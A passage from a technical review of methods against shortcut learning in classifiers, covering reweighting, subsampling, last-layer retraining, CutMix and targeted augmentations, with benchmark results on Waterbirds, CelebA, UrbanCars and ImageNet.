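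Subsampling reversed the effect of network size. A large network trained on the 3.4% of CelebA's training images that remained after balancing had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, close to the 11.3% average of the narrowest reweighted network. But a large network trained in the ordinary way on all the data had an average error of 4.6%, so subsampling improved the worst-group result while making the network considerably less accurate on the common groups.

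To find the cause of the failure, Sagawa and colleagues simulated data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them bias-aligned. The core features had 100 times the noise variance of the shortcut features. With reweighting, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. But large models did better than small ones when the shortcut features contained only noise, or when the groups were the same size. Increasing model size raised the worst-group error only if the bias-conflicting examples were rare enough and the shortcut was at least as informative as the core features.

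### Counting the examples a model has to memorise

The proposed explanation is based on memorisation. A model memorises a training example if it gets it right by using details that don't help with any other example, such as random noise in the image. A large enough model can memorise anything, so it can fit the training set perfectly whichever feature it mainly uses. The number of examples it has to memorise depends on that feature.

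Consider a model that relies on the background. If backgrounds are always easy to recognise, it gets all the bias-aligned images right and only has to memorise the bias-conflicting ones. In Waterbirds there are 184 + 56 = 240 of these. A model that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is too unclear to classify, whatever the background. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this is true of 10% of the images:

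| Training data | Images | Memorised if the model uses the background | Memorised if the model uses the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, equal weights | 4,795 | 240 | about 480 |
| All images, reweighted | 4,795 | 240 | about 480 |
| Subsampled | 224 | 112 | about 22 |

Reweighting doesn't change how many images a model has to memorise, because the model only has to memorise each image once, whatever the image's weight. Subsampling changes the number a lot. On the full training set, using the background requires less memorisation than using the bird once more than 5% of the birds are unclear. After subsampling, more than 50% would have to be unclear.

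It remains to explain why training should favour less memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues show this for a linear model with one core feature, one shortcut feature and a large number $N$ of noise features. Finding the maximum-margin classifier is equivalent to finding the shortest $\theta$ that classifies every training example correctly with some room to spare:

$$\min_\theta\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{for every } i.$$

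With many noise features, the noise in any one example is almost unrelated to the noise in the others. The model can memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to $\theta$, which barely affects any other prediction. Each memorised example makes $\theta$ longer. Let $n_c$ be the number of bias-conflicting examples, $n$ the total number and $s^2$ the combined variance of the noise features. For some positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, there is a solution that ignores the core feature with

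$$\|\theta\|^2\le c_1+\frac{c_2\,n_c}{s^2},$$

while every solution that ignores the shortcut has

$$\|\theta\|^2\ge\frac{c_3\,n}{s^2}.$$

If $n_c$ is much smaller than $n$, the shortest $\theta$ uses the shortcut. The full proof also covers models that combine the two features.

The resulting theorem shows that, with enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. It also shows that reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4 when there are no noise features and the model therefore cannot memorise.

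The theorem's conditions are much more extreme than those in any of the benchmarks. Its first part requires that at most one training example in 2,001 be bias-conflicting, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. It also requires at least 100 such examples, so the training set must contain more than 200,000 examples. At that size, the noise variance of the shortcut has to be about 270 times smaller than that of the core feature. The second part assumes unlimited data and a shortcut with no noise, so the two parts do not compare two models on the same dataset. The theorem proves that the failure can happen for the proposed reason. The simulation and the two image datasets provide the evidence that it happens under milder conditions.

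Sagawa and colleagues also point out that a model could rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is perfectly reliable, because the core feature might be more complicated and need larger parameters to use. Something like this seems quite likely for photographs, since recognising a bill or a webbed foot is probably harder than recognising water. In that case, counting unclear birds would be the wrong way to predict when reweighting fails.

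### Extreme examples in the larger groups

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation that does not rely on memorisation. It starts from the fact that a larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the largest of $n$ values is typically around $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. By this rough formula, the most extreme of 3,498 landbirds on land would be about 4.0 standard deviations out, and the most extreme of 56 waterbirds on land about 2.8.

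If one class is much larger than the other, the larger class's extreme examples push the maximum-margin boundary towards the smaller class. If the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts instead, so the classifier gives weight to the bias attribute.

Each group can be pictured as a round cloud of points, which shifts sideways when the background changes. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that if the large group's cloud extends further than the small group's by at least the size of this shift, the classifier converges to the one it would have learned without the small group. The large cloud then encloses the small one, so the bias-conflicting examples are never close enough to the boundary to affect it. Subsampling makes the clouds similar in size and, with high probability, lowers the worst-group error. If the values have a fixed maximum, as in a uniform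 distribution, a larger sample hardly extends any further, and discarding data brings no benefit.

The theorem compares subsampling with ordinary training, not with reweighting. But it should also apply to reweighting if training continues long enough, because reweighted and ordinary training converge to the same maximum-margin classifier.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also refitted the last layer of trained ResNet-50 networks on balanced subsamples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about the same when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four summary features, which leaves much less room for memorisation. The groups' feature values did not look uniform. These results are compatible with the theory but don't test it very strongly, because balancing the groups should help a model with four features whether or not extreme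 examples matter. A comparison with reweighting on the same four features would have been more informative.

### Stopping early and regularising

The theory describes the result of training indefinitely, but practical training usually stops long before that. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

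More recent work also suggests that training stays far from the maximum-margin limit in practice. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied the final layers of ResNet-50 and BERT-Base on the four benchmarks used in the 2021 comparison. These layers converged to the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly, and the smallest margin did not predict group accuracy well. These results counted against their initial hypothesis, which relied on the maximum-margin limit.

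Strong regularisation can also stop reweighting from failing. When Sagawa and colleagues increased the L2 penalty on CelebA from 0.0001 to 0.1, large reweighted networks no longer fitted the whole training set, and their worst-group error fell considerably. However, their average error rose, and a small network still had the lowest worst-group error. Subsampled models did reasonably well across most of the penalty strengths tested on Waterbirds and the simulated data.

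This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with the 2021 comparison, because choosing settings by worst-group accuracy favours those where the weights still work. Someone without bias labels for validation could easily train for too long or regularise too little. Subsampling is safer in that situation, as long as the smallest group has enough examples to learn from.

Recent methods still use weights successfully. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each example its own weight and claims higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than other methods that use bias labels only for validation. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also learns a weight for each example. For its best models, the groups did not have equal total weight, and examples from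 the same group often had quite different weights. Each paper evaluates its own method, but the results are good reason not to conclude that reweighting always fails in neural networks.

For pretrained models, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset can produce much more robust models than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one. This supports balancing, but it doesn't show whether reweighting the large dataset would have worked as well. Better pretrained features might make reweighting more reliable, because a model needs to memorise fewer examples when the core feature is clearer, though this is an extrapolation from the simulations.

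### Keeping the data and refitting the last layer

Subsampling discards most of the images even though they could still help a network learn what birds look like. Last-layer retraining avoids this waste. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train the whole network on all the data in the ordinary way, then refit the last layer on a small balanced set that they held out of training. Refitting is just a logistic regression on the features from the earlier layers, so it takes little computation, and only the held-out images need bias labels. (How few labels are enough is a separate question.)

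The method can work only if the network learns the core feature during ordinary training despite the shortcut. To check whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested it on normal images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
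|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could classify birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned useful features of the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy shortcut, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify that determined the right answer. When the two halves always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. But if the bottom half was a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, a new classifier fitted to these networks' features on balanced data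 still achieved high worst-group accuracy.

Retraining the last layer worked less well on the original training data than on held-out data, possibly because the network has already fitted the training images, so its features for the few bias-conflicting ones may not resemble those it computes for new images. Hill and colleagues suspected something similar when they investigated why retraining sometimes helps even when nobody has balanced the held-out data by group, but they found little support for the idea. In their experiments, retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but it helped a lot when the balance was better. The main benefit therefore seems to come from the balance of the held-out set, as it does in subsampling.

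Kirichenko and colleagues report that last-layer retraining also works on networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, where a few minutes on a single graphics processor significantly reduced their reliance on background and texture. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

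A new last layer can only use features that the earlier layers have already learned. In the experiment with two-part images, last-layer retraining had trouble when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck and the shortcut matched the class in every training image. The shortcut was so much easier to learn than the core feature that the network learned too little about the vehicles. When the shortcut matched the class in only 99% of training images, retraining could recover the core feature again. *$A^2$* (2026) makes the related objection that reweighting and last-layer retraining both intervene only after the shortcut has entered the network's features, and it proposes a method that changes the input instead.

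## What does CutMix do to shortcuts, and what must a targeted augmentation know?

Reweighting, subsampling and last-layer retraining can only use images already collected. Augmentation creates new ones, so it could supply thousands of waterbirds on land even though the training set has only 56. Untargeted augmentation needs no bias labels and very little extra computation, so it is attractive when the shortcuts are unknown. Targeted augmentation requires knowing which feature to change and having a way to change it.

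### Cutout, Mixup and CutMix

Cutout blanks out a random square of a training image and keeps the label. Mixup blends two whole images, like a double exposure, and blends their labels in the same proportion. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, combined the two ideas. They cut a rectangle out of one image, fill the hole with the same rectangle from another image, and mix the labels by area:

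$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B.$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mixing ratio $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that comes from image A. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the image. Mixup uses the same formula for the label, but its mixed image is $\tilde{x}=\lambda x_A+(1-\lambda)x_B$.

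Suppose image A shows a dog, image B shows a cat, both are 224 by 224 pixels, and $\lambda$ is 0.75. The patch then measures $224\times\sqrt{0.25}=112$ pixels on each side. The new image is the dog photograph with a patch of the cat photograph in it, and its label is 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. Yun and colleagues draw new pairs, patch positions and mixing ratios at every training step, with all ratios between 0 and 1 equally likely.

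Covering part of an object forces a network to use other parts, such as a dog's belly as well as its head. Cutout wastes the covered pixels, whereas CutMix fills them with a patch from another training image. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an error of 23.7% with standard training, 22.9% with Cutout, 22.6% with Mixup and 21.4% with CutMix. CutMix was not designed to remove shortcuts, and these error rates are weak evidence of whether it does, because most shortcuts that work on the training images also work on test images from the same source.

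### Why CutMix could weaken one shortcut and strengthen another

CutMix should weaken shortcuts that occupy a small part of the image. If the pasted patch covers a chest drain, the drain disappears but most of the label's weight stays on "collapsed lung", so the network has to find other evidence.

A theoretical result is consistent with this. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) shows that Cutout is better than ordinary training at learning rare features, and that CutMix is better still. The analysis divides an image into features that depend on the class, such as a cat's face, and noise that does not, such as the background. A background that correlates with the class would behave more like a feature than like noise, so the result gives no reason to expect CutMix to suppress it.

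CutMix could also strengthen a shortcut, because the label depends only on the patch's area, not its contents. A 56-pixel patch of forest contributes 1/16 of the label even though it shows no part of any object.

UrbanCars is a more extreme example. The car sits in a central square half as wide as the image, which is exactly the size of the patch when $\lambda$ is 0.75. If CutMix replaces the central square in an image of a sedan in an alley with the one from an image of a truck on a forest road, the result is a truck in an alley, with a little forest around it. The only vehicle is now a country car, but the image's CutMix label is 75% urban. A network that relied on the background would get this label nearly right, while one that relied on the car would get it wrong.

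Li and colleagues attribute CutMix's effect on background reliance to its label formula, which trains the network to predict each class in proportion to its area. The background usually has the largest area, and in UrbanCars it takes up more than two-thirds of the image. This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture, because they measured the effect without isolating its cause. One way to test it would be to paste the same patches but set the labels according to how much of each object remains visible. If the network still relied more on the background, the label formula could not be the main cause.

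### Results on UrbanCars and Waterbirds

The effect is large. The table shows Li and colleagues' UrbanCars results, averaged over six runs. A negative gap is a loss of accuracy. AugMix, another untargeted method, blends several randomly distorted versions of the same image.

| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
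| Cutout | 97.8 | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| Mixup | 98.3 | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| AugMix | 98.2 | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

CutMix narrowed the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but widened the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0. The CutMix network's accuracy was about 52% when the background mismatched, barely above chance, and about 10% when both attributes mismatched. Both changes fit the argument about area, since the object takes up at most 1/16 of the image and a patch can easily cover it.

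None of the other three methods reduced the combined gap by more than 7.4 points, so most of it remained. All of these figures are also somewhat favourable, because Li and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation images with labels for both attributes. Someone who uses an untargeted method because they lack labels couldn't do this.

On Waterbirds, CutMix lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 47.4%, while Mixup and Cutout raised it by one or two points. Mixup also mixes labels, but Li and colleagues used a much milder setting for it, in which most images stay almost unmixed, so the comparison doesn't show that Mixup would be safe at full strength. Mixup could still be less harmful than CutMix because it fades the object and the background equally, so that the label fits both.

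### The watermark shortcut in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also measured reliance on the watermark shortcut they had discovered in ImageNet's carton photographs. The watermark is often the name of a carton factory or one of its employees. Their test set, ImageNet-W, is the ImageNet validation set with semi-transparent white Chinese characters across the middle of each image.

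An ordinary ResNet-50 is 26.7 points less accurate on ImageNet-W than on the original images. Its accuracy on cartons rises by 40 points, because none of the original validation cartons has a watermark and adding one makes the network predict "carton". The overall drop depends a lot on the watermark's text. Li and colleagues chose characters that resemble the watermarks in the training images. The drop was only 6.1 points with the Chinese characters for the numbers one to six, and 6.4 points with the English word "shortcut".

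Training the whole network with CutMix reduced the drop on ImageNet-W from 26.7 points with ordinary training to 14.8. Mixup reduced it to 18.6 and Cutout to 18.0. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the supplement to the same paper gives 19.5 for CutMix and 12.3 for Mixup, but in both versions the drop is clearly smaller than with ordinary training.

This benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues froze an ordinary network and used CutMix only to retrain its last layer. The drop was then 25.8 points, compared with 25.4 without CutMix. CutMix may therefore help by changing which features the network learns, which retraining only the last layer can't do.

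CutMix slightly increased reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet too. Li and colleagues compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the object's own class and from random classes. CutMix widened the accuracy gap from 5.5 to 6.3 points with full training, and from 5.2 to 5.7 with a retrained last layer. These changes are much smaller than on UrbanCars, perhaps because many ImageNet objects fill more of the picture.

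### Does CutMix work on medical images?

Boland and colleagues object that random augmentation suits photographs better than medical images. A dog usually fills much of its photograph, but the visible sign of a disease may be small and faint. A random patch could cover it and remove what the diagnosis depends on. Random changes also don't systematically target a particular shortcut.

In 2025 they tested these methods on detecting pneumothorax in chest X-rays and malignancy in photographs of skin lesions. They added an artificial shortcut to the training images: faint noise over the whole picture, a small square in a fixed place, or one in a random place. They compared the share of diseased cases that a ResNet-18 detected when the shortcut pointed to the right class with the share it detected when the shortcut pointed to the wrong one. The table shows the difference between these two shares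 when the shortcut matched the class in every training image. A value of 1 means that the shortcut completely determined whether the network detected the disease, and 0 means that it made no difference.

| Training | X-ray, noise | X-ray, fixed square | X-ray, random square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
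| Mixup | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Cutout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Rotation and flips | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| CutMix | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Boland and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

CutMix did much better than ordinary training with the squares but made no real difference with the noise, as the argument about area would predict. Every patch from a noisy image keeps its noise, so the share of the picture with noise matches the mixed label exactly. The same argument predicts that CutMix should sometimes increase reliance on noise, but ordinary training already scores 1.00 here, so an increase was not possible. With a weaker link between noise and class (75%), CutMix scored 0.53 on the X-rays and ordinary training 0.45, but the results varied too much between runs for this difference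 to mean much.

The same experiments offer little support for the worry that CutMix covers signs of disease. If that were a serious problem, networks trained with CutMix should have done badly on X-rays without the artificial shortcut. Boland and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. Networks trained with CutMix had an AUC of 0.74 when the training images contained fixed squares and 0.78 when they contained random ones, compared with 0.75 for a network that never saw the shortcut. The skin results on images from the same source were almost as good. But on skin photographs from a different collection, networks trained with CutMix scored 0.56 and 0.53, about the same as with ordinary training and well below the 0.68 of a network trained on clean data.

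The comparison with Boland and colleagues' own method is not quite fair, because that method uses a second network trained on a hand-picked set of images without the shortcut. The augmentations did not have such a set. Boland and colleagues also ran the other methods at recommended settings, without tuning them to the medical data.

### Targeting a shortcut that someone has identified

A targeted augmentation requires knowing the type of shortcut, often where it is in each image, and how to change the shortcut without changing anything that matters. It doesn't require a bias label for every image.

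| Augmentation | Type of shortcut that someone must know | Location needed? | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background swap | Background | Outline of the object in each image | Cutting out, pasting and filling the hole |
| Style transfer | Texture | No, the whole image changes | A network that alters texture but keeps shapes |
| Watermark overlay | Watermarks, and roughly what they look like | No | A program that writes text onto images |
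| Rewriting text | Irrelevant words, phrases or style | Position in each text | A person or language model that preserves the answer |
| Generated image edits | A description of the feature to change | Usually, though another model may find it | An image generator that changes only this feature |

Watermark overlay is the simplest of these augmentations. Li and colleagues wrote random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters onto the training images, varying their number, size and position. Overlaying watermarks on every class makes them almost useless for predicting the class. Suppose 300 of the roughly 1,200 carton images in ImageNet have a watermark and no other image does, so cartons make up 100% of watermarked images. If training also includes a watermarked copy of each of the 1.2 million images, that share falls to about 0.12%, close to the 0.1% of all ImageNet images that are cartons.

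Adding watermarks is much easier than removing them. Li and colleagues point out that removal would require finding the watermarked images and marking the pixels to repair. A watermark detector could also rely on shortcuts, and might detect English watermarks but miss Chinese ones. Discarding the watermarked images would remove many photographs from Chinese shopping websites and might make the model worse on pictures from China.

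Background swaps require more information about each image. Li and colleagues use a segmentation model to separate the object from its background. They then take an image from a different class, fill the hole left by its object with a repeated piece of its background, and paste the first object on top. For texture, they apply style transfer, which repaints the image in a different style but roughly preserves its shapes.

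To compare these augmentations on ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on both the original and the altered images. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost when they added a watermark, changed the texture or replaced the background with one from a random class.

| Images used to retrain the last layer | Watermark drop | Texture drop | Background drop |
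|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| With random watermarks | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| With altered textures | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| With swapped backgrounds | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Each augmentation reduced the drop it was meant to reduce and barely changed the other two. Watermark augmentation was by far the most successful, cutting the drop from 25.4 to 5.8 points. This result also shows that a new last layer can learn to ignore the watermark even if the earlier layers still detect it, so CutMix's failure in the same setting can't be due to the frozen layers alone. Unlike training with random watermarks, training on CutMix images did not clearly discourage the last layer from using the watermark feature.

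Li and colleagues go further and argue that augmenting against one shortcut can amplify another. One example they give is the 25.9 for texture augmentation, which is only half a point more than without augmentation. They also report that adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points after texture augmentation, compared with 30 before. But the validation set has only about 50 cartons, so the difference amounts to three images. The safer conclusion is that changing textures doesn't reduce reliance on watermarks. Style transfer preserves the outlines of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them more visible, and background swaps leave the watermark in place because it lies across the carton.

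### Last Layer Ensemble

One way to address several known shortcuts is to combine augmentations. When Li and colleagues trained a single last layer on all three kinds of altered images, the watermark drop shrank to 6.7 points, but the texture drop was still 66.8 and the background drop 5.1. They suspect the augmentations are partly incompatible, because an altered image meant to weaken one shortcut may strengthen another.

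Their solution, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each augmentation and one for the original images. All of them share the earlier layers of the network. A further classifier learns to recognise which augmentation an image has undergone. For a new image $x$, it estimates the probability $P(d\mid x)$ of each type of alteration $d$, and the model combines the scores $z_d(x)$ of the last layers accordingly:

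$$z(x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,z_d(x).$$

If an image's texture looks altered, for instance, the last layer trained on altered textures has the most influence. On ImageNet, this reduced the watermark drop to 6.2 points, the texture drop to 61.0 and the background drop to 3.8. The classifier that recognises alterations matters a lot, since the watermark drop went back up to 17.8 points when Li and colleagues took a plain average of the last layers instead.

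On UrbanCars, Last Layer Ensemble used two augmentations, one that swapped in a background from the other class of car and one that swapped in an object from the other class. It had a background gap of −2.1 points, an object gap of −2.7 and a combined gap of −5.9, compared with a combined gap of −69.2 for ordinary training. Its in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, less than a point below that of ordinary training.

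Much of this improvement came from training the earlier layers, despite the method's name. Li and colleagues trained the whole network on UrbanCars, and when they trained only the last layers, the combined gap was still 43.3 points. How much the ensemble adds is unclear because they did not test a single last layer on the same swapped images. Alavi later trained a single network on exact background and object swaps and reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which suggests that separate last layers are not essential when the edits are accurate.

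The swaps on UrbanCars were as accurate as they could be, because Li and colleagues made them with the dataset's own masks and altered exactly the two attributes the benchmark measures. They also tested a less exact augmentation, which covers the car with grey or replaces everything outside its bounding box with random noise. It removed the object gap (+0.4 points) and reduced the combined gap to −19.4, but left the background gap at −16.0.

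A good result on these gaps doesn't prove that the network recognises cars properly. Steinmann and colleagues argue more generally that evaluations of shortcut remedies mainly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts, and that removing those can lead it to exploit others nobody has identified. Li and colleagues say that their method, Last Layer Ensemble, may amplify unknown types of shortcut. They recommend finding and interpreting the shortcuts before applying the method to them.

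### Edits made by generative models

Exact swaps are possible on Waterbirds and UrbanCars because researchers assembled the images from separate parts. With ordinary photographs, the finished picture has to be edited, which generative models can now do automatically. But the edit may fail to change the shortcut, or may change the core feature as well.

Alavi compared exact and generated edits in 2026. For the generated edits, a vision-language model first describes images the classifier gets wrong and images it confidently gets right. A language model uses the differences between the descriptions to propose possible shortcuts, such as "forest background". One model then finds the relevant region in each image, another repaints it, and a third checks that the object is still intact.

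Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% on Waterbirds and 20.0% on UrbanCars. Exact edits raised these figures to 94.0% and 94.1%, and generated edits raised them to 80.0% and 72.0%. The generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits switched the background between land and water. Generated edits did not help on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. Gender is probably harder to edit than a background because it isn't a separate part of the picture.

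Edits that change the core feature are rarer but can do more harm. Suppose random background swaps have made the background useless, but the images also have a watermark that matches the class 90% of the time. A model that relies on the watermark will be wrong on 10% of the training images. If more than 10% of the edits turn a waterbird into a landbird but keep the old label, the bird becomes a less reliable guide than the watermark. Alavi derives the general rule for a simple linear model with two equally common classes. If the core feature is perfectly reliable before editing, the share of such bad edits must stay below

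$$\delta^*=1-\sigma\!\left(\sum_j \ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}\right).$$

The sum covers the shortcuts that the edits leave unchanged, $\rho_j$ is the share of training images in which shortcut $j$ matches the class, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The value of $\delta^*$ is $1-\rho$ if one shortcut remains, as in the example, and 50% if none remain.

Real networks were more sensitive than that. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, Alavi randomised only the background and replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the images, without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the network was predicted to tolerate up to 10%. Accounting for one class being much rarer than the other lowered the predicted tolerance to 3%, which fitted the results better, but Alavi made this adjustment after the first prediction had failed.

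A small check by hand can catch the worst of these errors. When Alavi offered the system a type of edit that always replaced the bird, all 50 examples inspected were bad, and the system rejected the edit. Without this inspection, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%. The results need independent confirmation because they come from a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses using AI tools for the theory, code and experiments.

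### Rewriting text

Text is harder to edit safely because shortcut words often carry meaning too. In MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut, deleting "never" from "She never left" removes the shortcut but reverses the claim, so the original label may now be wrong. "She stayed" avoids the negation word and keeps the meaning. The rewriter must know which words to avoid and understand the sentence well enough to keep the label correct.

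Alavi cites earlier findings that training on edited text can be ineffective or harmful, and reports only a modest benefit. Alavi trained models on MultiNLI with 12 types of rewriting and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which superficial cues often give the wrong answer. Accuracy was 59.0% with ordinary training and 64.7% with all 12 types. Using the model's mistakes to select the most relevant types gave 62.8%, so trying to identify the shortcut first did not improve on using all 12. The selection picked only features of style.

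### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut beforehand. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. An image generator looks for a small alteration that changes the classifier's answer. If a "teacher" decides that the class hasn't changed, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. After each pass through the dataset, the classifier trains again on the enlarged set, and the process repeats.

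Suppose a classifier relies on gender to predict hair colour. The generator starts with an image of a blond woman and looks for a small change that changes the prediction to "not blond". One such change is to make her look like a man and leave her hair as it is. The teacher still labels the person blond, so the image joins the training set as a blond man, the group with the fewest real examples.

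The method depends on the generator changing one thing at a time. If it turned the blond woman into a dark-haired man, the class would change too, so the image would not expose the shortcut. Bender and colleagues chose a generator meant to avoid this kind of swap between the two largest groups.

The teacher can be a person, another model or a program. A human teacher needs to know the subject, but not how machine learning works or what the shortcut might be. Bender and colleagues consider human teachers impractical for experiments that need judgements on thousands of images. Their "oracle" teacher is a second classifier, trained on data without the spurious correlation. It disagrees with the first classifier when the alteration affected only the shortcut. The program checks where the image changed, using masks that show which parts matter for the class.

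The last two kinds need information that people usually lack. Anyone with enough unbiased data to train a good oracle could often use that data to train the final classifier. The masks are annotations too, although they mark the core feature instead of the bias attribute. So the method still needs human knowledge, but instead of identifying the background, an expert judges whether the picture still shows the same class, which they can do without having thought of the background.

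Bender and colleagues report better results than other methods on five datasets, including microscope images of tissue in which the shortcut came from differences between hospitals. They also use the teacher to decide which version of the classifier to keep, because validation images from the same source as the training images may share their bias. Their criterion is the proportion of altered validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A high proportion suggests that the classifier now relies on the core feature. But if the teacher makes the same mistake as the classifier, for example because the oracle's training data contained the same shortcut, the new labels and this criterion will be wrong in the same way.

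## Is balancing enough when every bias label is present and correct?

If every example has a correct bias label and no group is too small to learn from, joint balancing makes class and bias attribute independent in the training set. But a model learns from images or text, not from bias labels, and whether it ignores the attribute depends on how the data arose. Schrouff and colleagues analysed this with causal diagrams and tested joint balancing on four semi-artificial datasets, where it fully succeeded on only one.

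### What balancing should achieve

For inputs $x$, classes $y$ and attribute values $a$, applying the independence weights to the training distribution $P$ gives

$$Q(x,y,a)=P(x\mid y,a)\,P(y)\,P(a).$$

Schrouff and colleagues want a model trained on $Q$ to be both risk-invariant and optimal. A model is risk-invariant if its expected loss stays the same however strongly the attribute correlates with the class, as long as the class frequencies and the inputs within each group don't change. A model that always answers "landbird" is risk-invariant, so they also require optimality, which means having the lowest expected loss that any model can achieve.

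In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the simplest diagram for bird photographs, a hidden common cause, such as where the photographer went, points to both the class and the background type. The class points to the pixels of the bird, and the background type points to the pixels around it. No arrow directly connects the class and the background type, so their correlation is purely spurious.

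The table shows the results for the four datasets, in percent. In the data for the last two columns, neither the attribute nor any added second factor correlates with the class.

| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy on uncorrelated data | Worst-group accuracy on uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, purely spurious colour | Correlated | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
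| Digits, purely spurious colour | Jointly balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Product reviews | Only classes balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| Product reviews | Jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Digits with a second factor | Jointly balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits with entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

Schrouff and colleagues' formula for worst-group accuracy divides the data by attribute alone, but their reported accuracies are only consistent with groups defined by both class and attribute. A model that misclassified every example with one attribute value would be wrong on half of the uncorrelated data, so it could not reach the reported 67.2% overall accuracy.

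### When the class causes the image

The first dataset contains handwritten digits, and the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Schrouff and colleagues replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise. In the correlated version, the noise was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. The digit's class determines its shape but is linked to the noise only by this correlation, so the diagram is the same as for the birds.

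Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy here from 38.0% to 83.6%. It also changed the network's internal features. A simple classifier could predict the colour from the original network's features with 99.6% accuracy, but after balancing its accuracy fell to 48.6%, about chance.

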